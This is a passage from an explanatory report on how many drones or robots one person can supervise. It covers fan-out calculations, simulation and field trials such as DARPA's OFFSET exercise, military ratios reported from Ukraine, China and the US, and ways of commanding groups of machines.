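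The operator's performance may suffer too. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which people did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. The operator in the example would reach that level with 14 drones, at which point the mean wait would be 70 seconds.

The model leaves out much, including operator fatigue and urgent requests that jump the queue. If every request took exactly 30 seconds, the mean waits would halve. The figures are also long-run averages, and most missions would be over before the queue for 19 drones reached its average, which would take many hours.

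A drone's behavior while it waits matters even more. The model assumes that a waiting drone keeps generating requests, as it would if it kept finding new vehicles before the operator had looked at the earlier ones. A drone that circles until the operator responds adds no further requests to the queue. If all the drones do this, the mean waits for 10, 16 and 19 drones fall to about 19, 48 and 73 seconds. Delay still grows faster than the fleet, but it does not suddenly surge, because each waiting drone is one fewer that can generate requests. The drawback is that more of the fleet sits idle.

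### Several calls at once

An operator who is free much of the time can still have several requests waiting at once. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a robotics paper on teaching robots manual tasks, estimates that one person helping ten robots would be busy 8.5% to 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. The paper cautions that such averages don't limit how many alerts arrive together or how long a robot waits. In the drone example, a new request has at least two others ahead of it 25% of the time with 10 drones, 64% with 16 and 90% with 19.

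Those percentages assume that the drones' problems are unrelated. Ten drones normally keep the operator busy only half the time, but if jamming hits all ten at once, the operator deals with them one after another and the last waits four and a half minutes. If all ten were 60 seconds from a line they must not cross, like the drone in the border patrol, the operator would finish with the second just as the other eight crossed.

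A single order could turn all ten machines back if they all needed the same order. Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023) point out in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* that spreading one command over many robots reduces the interaction time for each and so raises fan-out.

The model may also be too strict in assuming that an operator handles only one request at a time. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of people remotely guiding automated vehicles past road works, found that operators could manage several requests in parallel, within limits, and were more satisfied with two than with one. The limits depended largely on how long the vehicles could go without attention. A car stopped at a traffic cone can usually wait longer than a drone drifting towards a border.

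### Adding delay to the formula

Cummings and Mitchell revised fan-out to take account of waiting:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Waiting time includes the time a machine spends in the queue and the time before the operator notices that it needs help. In the example, a 30-second wait lowers fan-out from 21 to 600 / 60 + 1 = 11. But the wait depends on the number of drones. At 16 drones the mean wait is 2 minutes, which gives a fan-out of 5, so 16 is too many. The assumed number of drones matches the calculated fan-out at between 10 and 11, about half the original estimate.

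The revised formula penalizes delay more than it describes how the operator spends time, because the operator is working on one drone while another waits. Cummings and Mitchell offer it as a more conservative upper limit, not as an exact prediction of how many vehicles a person can control.

In a test of the calculation, 12 people each supervised four simulated aircraft on a mission to destroy air defences. Each had one of four kinds of software support, ranging from a table of times to a system that armed and fired automatically unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. Counting the delays lowered estimated capacity by between 36% and 67%, with the smallest reduction for the automatic system.

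Aircraft waited an average of 264 seconds when the operator had not noticed that they needed help, compared with 35 seconds when they were queuing for the operator's attention. Cummings and Mitchell counted the unnoticed delays only when the operator was doing nothing else, so these delays reflected lost awareness rather than a full schedule. People whose software suggested ways to smooth out busy periods did worst, because they became absorbed in perfecting the timetable and lost track of the aircraft. Only three people used each version of the software, so the differences between versions are uncertain, but unnoticed problems caused most of the waiting in both the easy and the hard sessions.

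The operator also spends part of every interaction working out where the drone is and what it was doing. Crandall and colleagues observe that a robot's performance can keep falling during this time, so the operator has to turn to it before its performance reaches the threshold. Cummings and Mitchell included this delay in interaction time because they could not measure it separately. Their software recorded when an operator clicked on an aircraft, but not when the operator had understood its situation.

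*Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (Hussein, Ghignone and colleagues, 2018), a survey of research on people and robot swarms, reports that recovering from an interruption can take up to 7 seconds. If the 30 seconds in the example left out a 7-second recovery, each interaction would take 37 seconds, and the original fan-out would fall from 21 to 17. In the queue, the mean wait with 10 drones would double to about a minute, and with 16 drones the operator would be busy almost 99% of the time.

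### Testing the assumptions

Crandall and colleagues used measurements from people working with one or two robots to predict how long teams of three robots would take to find a series of goals. They then had 24 other people run the teams. The predictions were close in simple mazes but too pessimistic in complex ones when most of the robots needed frequent instructions. The model did not allow for a shortcut people had found, which was to place robots in different parts of the maze and ignore any robot with no goal nearby. The formula treats each machine as a separate job, so it can underestimate how many machines a person can supervise when some can be left idle. It can also overestimate that number when the machines get in each other's way.

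Neglect and interaction times also depend on a machine's surroundings and speed. When Olsen and Wood reduced the density of obstacles from 35% to 22%, the fan-out of their most capable robots rose from 5.1 to 9.1. Tripling the speed of their simplest robots cut their fan-out from 2.5 to 0.9, so people could not keep even one of them moving all the time. A drone may therefore need far more attention over a town than over open farmland, and a ratio of drones to operators measured over farmland could be unsafe over a town. The robots in the study were simulated and never crashed, so participants had more reason to trust them than they would have had with real ones.

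The formula also assumes that a machine asks for help whenever it needs it, and only then. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, criticise it for ignoring false alarms. If each real request in the example came with a false one that took 10 seconds to dismiss, fan-out would fall from 21 to 16. A machine that doesn't detect its own error, like the parked drone that misidentifies a vehicle with high confidence, is more dangerous because it doesn't ask for help.

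### Running machines and checking them

Fan-out is the number of machines a person can keep busy. In Olsen and Wood's experiments, a robot counted as active if it was moving. Olsen and Goodrich acknowledge that a robot can look effective because it is quickly approaching its target, when it is actually losing ground by heading into a dead end. A surveillance drone that follows a farm lorry it has mistaken for a military one also counts as a success by this measure.

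Automation raises fan-out mainly by lengthening neglect time, so people can attend to each robot less often and run more of them. Olsen and Wood compared three types of robot with the same controls: those that stopped at the first obstacle, those that bounced off and carried on, and those that planned a path around what they could see. From the simplest to the most capable, activity time more than tripled and fan-out rose from 1.5 to 5.1, while the effort per interaction hardly changed.

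In the drone example, better software that doubled neglect time to 20 minutes would raise fan-out from 21 to 41, but it would also double the longest time a drone goes unobserved. If the operator looks at a drone only when it signals for help, a mistake the drone cannot detect would last about 10 minutes on average instead of 5, long enough to fly 12 kilometres at 20 metres per second. With twice as many drones and each mistake lasting twice as long, about four times as many drones would be going wrong unnoticed at any moment. To keep that number the same, the new software would have to make such mistakes only a quarter as often.

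Checking therefore needs its own calculation. Suppose the operator must catch silent mistakes within about 2 minutes, and so looks at every drone for 10 seconds every 2 minutes. That takes 8.3% of the operator's time per drone, on top of the 5% spent on the drone's own requests. At 13.3% each, the operator has time for at most seven drones, which take up 93% of the operator's time. Keeping the operator below 70% busy would reduce the number to five. The same operator thus has a fan-out of 21 but can check only five to seven drones. Even this lower figure assumes that a 10-second look is enough to reveal a mistake.

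*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) is a rare study in which researchers both calculated fan-out and measured what operators knew. Six experienced drone pilots wore headsets showing a three-dimensional model of a city and supervised simulated drones inspecting buildings. The fan-out was 10.6, which Xu and colleagues call an upper bound because real-world delays and errors would take up more of the pilots' time. The researchers paused the simulation at intervals to ask the pilots about the state of the mission and the drones.

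With 5 drones, each drone inspected 39.6 points on average, and the pilots scored 0.86 out of 1 on questions about the drones' status. With 10 drones, still within the calculated limit, each drone inspected almost as many points (38.2), but the pilots' score dropped to 0.63. With 15 drones, output fell to 32.1 points per drone and the score fell slightly, to 0.61. Part of that fall in output was probably due to a lack of work, since the site had only 532 points, or about 35 per drone. Six pilots are too few to establish a threshold. But a commander who looked only at the inspection totals would have seen output nearly double between 5 drones and 10, and would not have known that the pilots had lost track of much of what the drones were doing.

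## How many machines has one person supervised in trials and in war?

Trials have put one person in charge of between two and more than a hundred machines. The range is wide mostly because the tasks differed. Operators who had to follow what each drone's camera was showing struggled with more than two or three drones. Those who mainly approved routes and targets could usually handle no more than four or five. One person has directed about a hundred, but only by giving orders to groups and leaving the rest to software. Very few trials tested whether the operator would notice a machine making a mistake, and reports from war contain little information about this.

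### Simulations from 2004 to 2009

Olsen and Wood, whose races with simulated robots helped to establish fan-out, also looked for the point where adding robots stops helping. According to Becker, Ertel and McLurkin's *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), the gains levelled off at about eight robots, and Olsen and Wood expected that number to depend heavily on the task.

*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) compared seven simulation studies and recorded the most vehicles one person had controlled effectively in each. In every study, software kept the vehicles stable in flight. Operators who still had to help with navigation or the sensors managed one or two drones. When software proposed routes and actions for the operator to approve, they managed four or five. They managed eight to twelve only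 when software navigated by itself or acted unless the operator vetoed it in time. The maximum, twelve, was for Tomahawk cruise missiles, which fly fast and do not come back, so the operator had little to do except choose targets.

The higher numbers thus came from taking decisions away from the person. The review also includes evidence that this can worsen results. In one set of experiments with up to four drones, operators performed better and understood the situation better when they had to approve each plan than when they had only a limited time to veto it. In another, simulated combat drones proposed their own targets to an operator who supervised four, six or eight of them. The proposals were usually right, the operators got into the habit of accepting them, and under the higher levels of automation the drones destroyed more objects that were not targets. The designers settled on four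 drones per operator.

Cummings, Bruni and colleagues point out a further weakness in most of these studies, which is that they relied on expert observers to judge whether the operator was performing acceptably and had no common measure of performance. A related study of one mission, an attack on enemy air defences, measured performance by fuel used, targets missed and delays caused by the operator. It combined experiments on people with a computer model, which predicted that performance would be best with two to four combat drones and would fall sharply beyond about five.

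Robert Tollast may be referring to that estimate in *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a July 2026 RUSI commentary. He says an unnamed 2007 study predicted that nobody could reliably control more than five vehicles, even with perfect automation, and replies that one person can now control 100. If this is the study he means, the comparison is misleading, because the limit of five applied to armed aircraft on a demanding mission, and the 2007 review itself listed twelve missiles for one operator.

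### The claim of 80 drones

In its 2018 note, the UK Ministry of Defence claims that one person can control 80 or more drones, citing a 2004 work by Michael Lewis and others. That work appeared in a book as Lewis, Polvichai and colleagues (2006), *Scaling-up Human Control for Large UAV Teams*. It concerns wide area search munitions, a cross between a drone and a bomb. The publisher's abstract gives no number of munitions per operator.

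Cummings, Bruni and colleagues reviewed this chapter and took from it a limit of eight, not 80. They add that even the eight depended on munitions that could detect targets and divide up tasks without human help, which no munition in service could then do. The ministry's figure could come from a misplaced digit, or from confusing what software can coordinate with what a person can control. Two of the chapter's authors also worked on Scerri, Liao and colleagues (2004), *Coordinating very large groups of wide area search munitions*, in which 200 munitions worked together to find and destroy ground targets. The abstract describes this as a demonstration of coordination software and mentions no test of an operator. Neither explanation is certain, but planners should not rely on the figure of 80.

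Later work by two of the same researchers found a much lower limit for robots that needed more guidance. *Human Teams for Large Scale Multirobot Control* (Lee, Chien and colleagues, 2009) reports that people who steered search-and-rescue robots by setting waypoints were at or beyond their limits with 12. The researchers then gave pairs of operators 24 robots. Some pairs split the robots, 12 each, while others shared all 24 as a pool. The pairs that split them searched slightly more ground but found no more victims. This result offers little support for the ministry's idea of a pool of machines that many operators draw on, although a pool might help more when operators are spread out and each can see something different.

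### Hundreds of robots, one order

One person can control hundreds of machines at once if every machine gets the same order. Becker and colleagues put a game online in which players steered up to 500 simulated robots, and collected more than 11,000 sessions. Each key press pushed all the robots in the same direction. Players moved a large object through a maze fastest with around 130 robots. In another test, they finished sooner when the screen showed only the group's average position and spread than when it showed every robot.

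The ratio in this game is real, but players did not have to know what any particular robot was doing. A robot stuck in a corner made little difference to them. An armed drone that strays from its group matters more, and a display of the group's average position might hide it.

Later trials used real aircraft. Tollast reports that researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School controlled 50 drones from one ground station in 2015, and that an F-18 fighter launched 100 small Perdix drones in a demonstration in late 2016. Both events showed that software could keep large groups flying together. Tollast reports no measurement of what the people in charge noticed or could have stopped.

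### Experienced operators in 2016

In *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016) gave military drone operators two different jobs in a simulated control room. They found that one operator could handle five times as many drones in one job as in the other.

Five reservists with at least four years' experience did the easier job, which was checking the drones' condition. They began with five drones and a paper checklist of acceptable readings. They took five minutes to check a single drone, three minutes on average to notice that one had left its route, and 13 minutes to trace a fault to its source. Within an hour they called the work exhausting.

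The researchers then changed the display so that the software marked abnormal readings. Operators now spotted most faults within about five seconds, and did as well with ten drones as with five. When the researchers added an alert for drones leaving their route, the time operators took to notice a deviation fell from three minutes to five seconds. Operators could now handle 15 to 17 drones. With an earlier version of the display, they had felt they were losing control when the 17th arrived.

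The researchers then added graphs of each reading over time, to help operators understand a fault as well as notice it. Operators traced 95% of faults to their source in under five minutes, but reading the graphs took time, so they could now supervise only ten drones. These were faults that sensors could measure, such as abnormal engine readings, whereas a drone that had mistaken a bus for an armoured vehicle would have had normal readings.

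In the harder job, which used the drones' cameras, ten experienced operators did well with two drones following one car. They kept a camera locked on the car 42% of the time, compared with 31% with one drone. Then the researchers gave each operator three drones and three tasks: guard a building, track a suspicious vehicle and scan a shoreline. Each session lasted four minutes and contained eight events, no two at the same time. Only three operators completed the sessions with some success, and the other seven quit before the end.

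Porat and colleagues next built tools for the operators, such as a command that made a camera revisit a list of points automatically, and set a simpler task of watching one building. An operator with three drones and these tools missed 3% of the vehicles entering and leaving. A team of three operators without the tools missed 1%, but more often reported the same vehicle twice, and took 13 minutes to settle into the work, compared with 3.5 minutes for the lone operator. With four drones, single operators felt lost, and some ignored the fourth. The researchers concluded that three drones per operator was the limit for this kind of work, and began to study how a team should share drones instead of how many one person can control.

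Even one robot can be too much for one person to handle. In the same series of studies, pairs of operators drove a slow ground robot along a border fence, one steering while the other looked for hazards. When one person did both jobs, they missed 6% of obstacles rather than 3%, and took seven seconds rather than four to recognise one. Only three people took the solo test, so the exact figures are unreliable.

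British trials in the same year are consistent with this. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and the company QinetiQ tested how well operators coped with four or five systems at once. The ministry's 2018 note reports that they could cope, provided no single system required concentrated attention. When one task became significantly more demanding, operators gave the others much less attention, whether or not they meant to. The note does not give the number of operators or their error rates, so the result is a useful warning but a weak basis for limiting the number of systems per operator.

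### DARPA's hundred-robot exercise

The best evidence that one person can supervise a hundred machines comes from a November 2021 exercise in an Army training town at Fort Campbell in the United States. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held it as the final exercise of OFFSET, its programme on robot swarms in cities. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude that one person can supervise such a swarm in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, but they studied a swarm their own team had built, and both "swarm commanders" were developers who had worked on the project since 2017.

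The swarm was made up of small commercial quadcopters and ground rovers that cost about $750 to $3,900 each. On its missions, it had to search the town, find a high-value target and secure it, while simulated enemies and explosives disabled vehicles. The commander stood in a room with no view of the robots, wearing a virtual-reality headset, and mostly gave orders for tasks such as surveying a building, which the software could assign to suitable vehicles.

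The figure of 100 includes simulated vehicles. On 16 November, the team set out 91 real vehicles, and one commander launched 74 of them in the first 35 minutes. The team then added 30 simulated vehicles, and the commander deployed 103 different vehicles. They were not all active at once, because the quadcopters' batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes and the simulated enemies disabled many vehicles early on. The next day the same commander had more than 100 vehicles working at once, but all of them were simulated. The largest force, on 18 November, had 140 real vehicles and 50 simulated ones, and two commanders shared it.

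Operating the aircraft also took more people than a single commander. Safety spotters stood in the field, other team members changed batteries, and someone walked through the launch area to revive aircraft that the simulated enemies had disabled. The commanders said that conversations with colleagues added to their workload.

#### What the workload figures measured

Adams and colleagues estimated workload every five seconds, on a scale from 0 to 100. The commanders wore a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone picked up their speech. Software turned these signals into a score, having been trained on an earlier simulation in which one person supervised one drone. A score of 60 or more counted as overload.

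Of 12,181 usable estimates from twelve shifts, 377 reached the overload threshold. That is 3.1%, or about 31 minutes in 17 hours. The paper gives 3.2%, apparently from dividing 377 by the number of normal estimates instead of the total. Its abstract says that the estimates crossed the threshold "frequently", which is also defensible because overload occurred in eight of the twelve shifts. The overall share is low because overload usually came in short bursts and the shifts included long calm periods. In the 35 minutes when visitors were watching on 16 November, 16% of the estimates showed overload.

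The measurements were rough. The headset had no eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload using an average from a model of the earlier task. One commander considered visual work the largest part of the job, at 35%. The noise meter failed in every shift, and speech data were missing for several. Stress also raised the estimates of physical effort, even when the commander was hardly moving. These faults bias the score in different directions. The commanders generally rated their own workload lower than the software's estimates, with averages of 33 and 47.

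#### What triggered overload

The number of vehicles was a poor guide to overload. One commander was overloaded in 9.5% of the estimates, the highest share of any shift, while directing only 26 vehicles, all simulated, from a hotel conference room. Three days later, with around 90 real vehicles in the field, the same commander was overloaded in 0.5% of the estimates. The gap is large, but the hotel figure is less certain because the researchers lacked speech data for that session.

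What the commander had to do mattered more. Several situations recur in the record:

- **Giving orders to particular vehicles.** Both commanders said that having to select particular vehicles added to their workload, and one called it tedious and prone to error. One described feeling "red lined" when the automatic selection could not be trusted to tell simulated drones from real ones. A wrong choice could have launched a real drone near the safety crew.
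- **Clearing traffic jams.** Launching dozens of vehicles together left many of them blocking one another. The vehicles usually sorted this out themselves, but with visitors watching, the commander stepped in early.
- **Working out what had happened.** The highest score of the visitors' day, 70, came as the commander tried to establish which vehicles were still blocked, and whether those coming back had finished their tasks or been knocked out. The longest overload of that day, three and a half minutes, came from a similar check.
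- **Dealing with failures.** The longest overload of the whole exercise lasted four minutes and 15 seconds on 17 November, when the communications network kept failing and the commander's orders were not getting through. Later in that shift quadcopters began dropping out of the sky in high wind, just after the commander had lost the data showing where they were.

Oversight matters most in the last two situations. A commander who cannot tell whether a machine has finished or failed has no good basis for stepping in. In other shifts, which one commander described as "flying blind," the team kept issuing orders while position data arrived at least half a minute late.

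When the two commanders divided the town between them on 18 November, the one wearing the sensors never reached overload and said the arrangement lightened the load. The other felt busier because of the extra conversation and having to work out whose orders had caused events near the boundary.

#### Printed tags in place of targets

Nobody in the exercise had to study a blurred picture and decide whether a figure was holding a rifle or a shovel, which is the hardest kind of judgement in a real attack. Printed square codes called AprilTags, designed for cameras to read easily, stood in for civilians, enemy fighters, explosives and the high-value target. When a drone's camera read a code, software looked it up in a table and put the right symbol on the commander's map.

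Adams and colleagues accept that a system recognising real objects would make more false identifications or have to display confidence levels, and that either could add to the commander's workload. They expect even a few live video feeds to do the same. Video had been of little use in the team's earlier exercises because the images were poor and bandwidth was limited. The researchers did not measure how often or how quickly a commander noticed a vehicle doing the wrong thing. The exercise is therefore good evidence that a trained person can keep about a hundred simple robots busy, but it does not show how many armed ones the same person could oversee.

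### When the number changes during a task

Commanders at Fort Campbell constantly gained and lost vehicles, as would any operator whose drones crash, run out of power or pass to someone else. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) tested how such changes affect the person monitoring the vehicles.

Thirty-four people recruited online watched seven-second clips of coloured drones flying across a screen in a flock. In each clip one drone vanished. The participants chose its colour from four options, then rated their workload from 1 to 7. Sixteen people watched flocks of 4 to 20 drones, and the number stayed the same or changed by two between clips. The other 18 watched flocks of 8 to 24, and the number changed by up to 16.

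Small changes in the number of drones had little effect on accuracy but did affect how hard the task felt. Compared with when the number stayed the same, people generally reported an equal or lower workload after a small increase and an equal or higher one after a small decrease, as though the effort of watching the larger group had carried over. Twelve drones could therefore feel harder to someone who had just been watching fourteen than to someone who had just been watching ten.

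When the number of drones changed by eight, the lingering effect on workload disappeared and accuracy began to suffer. In every comparison of that size, people were less accurate just after an increase than when the number had stayed the same, and more accurate just after a drop. Participants said sudden increases were stressful or made them panic.

Hunt and colleagues suggest adding drones gradually, and using large changes to relieve operators of the lingering workload. Using large changes makes sense only when taking drones away, since large increases made people less accurate. This matters for a force that wants to hand machines between operators mid-mission, because an officer who takes over eight drones from a colleague may be worst at watching them in the first moments.

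It is uncertain how far this carries over to military work, because the participants were members of the public, each test lasted seven seconds, and the groups were small. Hunt and colleagues also note that software could often report a lost drone automatically. Still, this is one of the few experiments to test whether people notice that something has gone wrong in a group. Xu and colleagues studied the same problem by asking drone pilots what they knew, and found that the pilots lost track of much of the fleet as its size increased from five drones to ten.

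### Ratios in war and in military plans

Armies in combat have been slower to raise the number of machines per operator than demonstrations might suggest. In his July 2026 commentary, Tollast writes that live-fire trials have shown swarms to some extent, but Ukraine has not used them on any meaningful scale. A Ukrainian specialist described the combat swarm to him as "the holy grail". Tollast thinks it more accurate to describe present technology as one operator with many platforms than as a swarm.

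Euromaidan Press's August 2026 account of Lasar's Group supports him. A pilot with several bombers in the air still connects to each one for its strike, so the ratio is one to one at the moment of attack. Ukraine's cargo drone operators likewise take manual control for the final minutes. In both cases, one person supervises more aircraft during the journey, when there is little to decide, and handles them one at a time when the task calls for judgement.

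Ukraine's best-known large attack, Operation Spiderweb in 2025, used 117 partly autonomous drones against Russian strategic bombers. Tollast calls this "swarm-like" but does not say how many people controlled the drones, so we can't calculate how many drones each person controlled. He also points out that counting only operators understates the number of people involved, since each Ukrainian operator has support from drivers, engineers and specialists in communications, bomb assembly and electronic warfare.

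Tollast bases his case for higher ratios partly on long-range strikes. He argues that one operator with a planning app could launch tens of fixed-wing drones, and cites evidence that Russian salvos of hundreds, planned without such software, have been less efficient than smaller ones. A high ratio is plausible here because most decisions come before launch. The operator then has less to oversee afterwards, even if something has changed at the target.

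#### China's 200 drones

The highest reported ratio for real military aircraft is one soldier to 200 drones, in a test by China's National University of Defence Technology. DroneXL, a trade news site, reports that in January 2026 the Chinese military broadcast footage of the soldier directing the fixed-wing drones, which several vehicles had launched at the same time.

The test, as reported, gives almost no evidence about oversight, though it may well have shown impressive coordination between the drones. The military that owns the drones chose what to broadcast, and DroneXL gives no details of what the soldier could see, how often the soldier intervened or what happened when a drone failed. A soldier who presses one button to start a programmed flight would look much the same on film as a soldier who can recognise and recall any one of 200 drones.

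#### American wingman drones

The US Air Force plans to have each person supervise far fewer machines, in a much harder job. Fighter pilots will direct its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, armed drones that will fly alongside their crewed jets. The service has ordered two designs into production and wants at least 500 aircraft by 2032. According to *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026), past proposals have ranged from three to eight drones per crewed fighter, and it is unclear how many the Air Force now expects one person to manage.

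On 1 December 2026 Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, the military deputy in the Air Force's acquisition office, warned that pilots might not cope. He said that a massive mental load was already overwhelming the ability of operators in general to do everything required of them in real time. He said of the drones that "we risk drowning people in the data" once the Air Force has connected all the sensors. He compared the solution to a mobile phone, which is complex inside but simple to use, and argued that choosing what to shoot must become a largely intuitive decision.

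Cropsey did not present a trial or propose a ratio, but his warning carries some weight because his office oversees testing as well as buying. Earlier evidence also supports it. Most of the operators Porat and colleagues tested could not manage three drones on three separate tasks, even though they sat in a control room and had no aircraft of their own to fly. A fighter pilot with three drone wingmen, let alone eight, would need drones that demand far less attention. A simpler display would help, but somebody would have to decide what to leave out, and the pilot could not question information that was not shown.

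The table compares these results. The last column shows whether anyone measured the person's ability to detect a machine's error, rather than how busy the person was or how much work the machines did.

| Setting | Machines per person | Task | What was measured | Detection of machine error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olsen and Wood, simulation, 2004 | Gains levelled off at about 8 | Directing robots to goals | Robots kept moving | No |
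| Combat drones in the review by Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, simulation | 4 to 8 | Approving targets that the drones proposed | Objects destroyed, including wrong ones | Indirectly, through wrong targets accepted |
| Air-defence mission in the same review, simulation and model | Best at 2 to 4, worse beyond about 5 | Attacking air defences | Fuel, missed targets and delays | No |
| Porat and colleagues, simulation, 2016 | About 15 | Checking drones' condition | Time to spot and trace faults | Yes, for faults that sensors could flag |
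| Porat and colleagues, simulation, 2016 | 3, and most operators failed | Three separate camera tasks | Whether operators completed the tasks | No |
| UK defence laboratory and QinetiQ, 2016 | 4 or 5 | Active work with several systems | Ability to cope; no figures given | Not stated |
| Adams and colleagues, OFFSET field exercise, 2021 | About 100, some simulated | Searching a town marked with printed tags | Estimated workload | No |
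| Xu and colleagues, simulation, 2026 | 5, 10 and 15 | Inspecting buildings | Points inspected; knowledge of drones' status | Partly, through questions about status |
| Hunt and colleagues, online experiment, 2026 | 4 to 24 | Watching a flock on a screen | Accuracy and self-rated workload | Only for a drone that vanished |
| Lasar's Group, Ukraine, 2026 | Several in transit, 1 during a strike | Bombing | No trial data reported | None reported |
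| Chinese demonstration, 2026 | 200 | Launching and directing a group | No trial data reported | None reported |
| US wingman drones, planned | 3 to 8 proposed | Air combat beside a crewed fighter | No trial data reported | None reported |

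## How can one person direct a group instead of single machines?

The commanders at Fort Campbell handled about a hundred vehicles mostly by giving orders to groups. A commander chose a task and a place, and software picked the vehicles, planned their routes and reported what they found. This saves the commander much attention, but the commander sees less of each vehicle, and one mistake in the software or the order can affect the whole group.

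### From an order to moving vehicles

*Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023) lists four parts of the system: the vehicles, a mission planner, the commander's virtual-reality interface and the "dispatcher", a central program that passes orders to the vehicles. The team called its group orders "tactics". Walker, Hamell and colleagues (2023), in *Immersive Interaction Interface (I3)*, describe the interface, which they built. With it, a commander could order five drones to survey a building in two clicks. The order then went through these steps:

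1. **Choosing the task.** The commander clicks on the building and then on the tactic. The interface fills in preset values for the rest, such as a flying height of 10 to 50 metres and a maximum of five vehicles, which the commander can change.
2. **Choosing the vehicles.** The dispatcher looks for nearby vehicles with enough battery, the right equipment and no other task. To survey a building, one drone's camera has to point down at the roof, and the other four need cameras that point ahead at the walls. If it cannot find them, it notifies the commander.
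3. **Moving.** Each vehicle plans its own route. Drones climb above the rooftops, cross the town and descend to look at the walls. In some tactics the dispatcher keeps the vehicles apart, and in others they share their positions and avoid one another. If a drone stays blocked, the commander can order a "nudge", which makes it climb and plan a new route.
4. **Replacing tired batteries.** When a drone's battery runs low, another drone can take over its part of the task while the first returns to the launch area.
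5. **Reporting.** Software on each vehicle interprets the camera's pictures and sends back a label. Shane Clark, who led Raytheon BBN's work on the project, says in Popular Science's *An inside look at how one person can control a swarm* that the vehicles never sent a raw picture, only a notice such as "this picture is a hazard".

The commander's map showed the vehicles' positions throughout. Messages and sounds drew attention to selected events, mainly discoveries, disabled vehicles and failures. If the survey failed, for example, a synthetic voice announced "Surveil failed".

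The team also made many decisions before each mission, when it wrote a plan of linked tactics. Some tactics started automatically when earlier ones finished, while others waited for the commander's signal. Walker and colleagues compare the commander at this stage to a conductor, who controls the timing while the players follow a written score.

Commanders issued an average of 147 tactics per shift in the final exercise, up from 33 in the previous one. Walker and colleagues attribute the faster tasking mainly to better menus and mission-plan controls. Commanders could give orders quickly, but the count does not show whether they had time to check the results.

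### Three forms of command

OFFSET's tactics come from an older idea called Playbook, which borrows from team sports. Like a coach calling a play, an operator picks a general pattern and specifies as much or as little of it as the situation requires. Software fills in the rest within set constraints. One OFFSET tactic, for example, sends drones to surround a point, brings them lower and then has them try to disable a hazard there. The commander can predict this sequence because people wrote it in advance.

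Goal-based command leaves more decisions to the software. The commander describes a result and some limits, and the software works out which tasks will achieve it.

| Form of command | Example | What the person decides | What passes to software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders to each machine | "Drone 12, go to the north door" | Which machine goes where, and when | Steady flight and the details of the route |
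| Preset group tactics | "Survey building 17" | The task, the place and the start time | Which machines to use, their routes and their replacements |
| Goals with limits | "Find the missing patrol by noon and stay west of the river" | The result, its priority and what the machines must not do | Which tasks to carry out and in what order, as well as everything above |

These forms differ in how quickly the operator's work grows as machines are added, which Walker and colleagues describe with a notation from computer science. If one person steers *n* independent machines, the effort grows in proportion to *n*. If the person must also coordinate them with one another, it grows roughly with *n*², as the number of pairs does. Five drones make 10 pairs, and fifty make 1,225. A swarm is meant to keep the effort almost constant by having software coordinate the machines while the person directs the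 group as a whole.

Real missions spanned more than one row of the table. Early in a shift, OFFSET's commanders relied on the plan and on group tactics. Later, as faults accumulated and tasks involved a single hazard in one doorway, they often went back to directing vehicles one at a time, sometimes from waypoint to waypoint. Directing the vehicles therefore took more effort again when the automation was least reliable.

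### Goals in plain language

The Pentagon wants to bring goal-based command to mixed fleets. On 13 January, its Defense Innovation Unit (DIU, 2026) announced a $100 million prize challenge for an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, software that turns speech, text or touch into instructions for many kinds of uncrewed vehicle. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs one of the sponsors, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, wanted people to state "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" without clicking through menus.

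Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* (2026) quotes sample orders from the guidance to companies. One, "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left", names the vehicles and the formation, so it leaves little to interpret. Another is for vehicles to hold position and save their batteries "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". The software has to determine what counts as a threat and whether one has crossed the line. The group might react to a fishing boat when the commander had an armed speedboat in mind. The order also does not specify what the vehicles should do after a threat crosses, so the software must get that from somewhere else or request it.

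The guidance assumes that jamming and obstacles will interrupt communications, so the software may be unable to request the operator's input. The document therefore requires a realistic picture of which links are working and what the vehicles are doing by themselves, "preventing false assumptions of control". A drone's last known position can stay on a map after the radio link has failed, so an operator may believe that an order to stop would still get through.

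Speech recognition can also fail in the field. Walker and colleagues planned to rely heavily on speech but dropped it after repeated failures in the field, which they blamed on an ageing recognition program, poor microphones and noisy rooms. Speech software has improved since then, but battlefields are still noisy. If the software gets a building number wrong in a group order, several vehicles go to the wrong place.

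The Pentagon said on 19 November that it had advanced the programme, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). The evaluation covered how well operators could task, manage and understand the vehicles, but the department will publish the results only when the challenge ends. A Navy SEAL involved said the programme was building capabilities that "cut operator workload". Without figures, outsiders cannot tell whether operators also understood what their vehicles were doing.

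The British company BAE Systems makes similar promises in *Stop operating drones. Start commanding swarms* (2026). It describes a controller that takes spoken or written goals and lets each drone make decisions locally while coordinating with the others, so that the rest reorganise if one drops out. The company claims that "capability scales without scaling workload", but gives no measurements. It also concedes that drone swarms are a long way from real deployment.

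### Displays and layers of software

A person commanding a group needs a display that shows the whole group without too much detail. OFFSET's interface received hundreds of updates a second, so its designers had to decide in advance what the commander would see. They used a virtual sand table, a three-dimensional model of the town that the commander could turn, enlarge and look inside.

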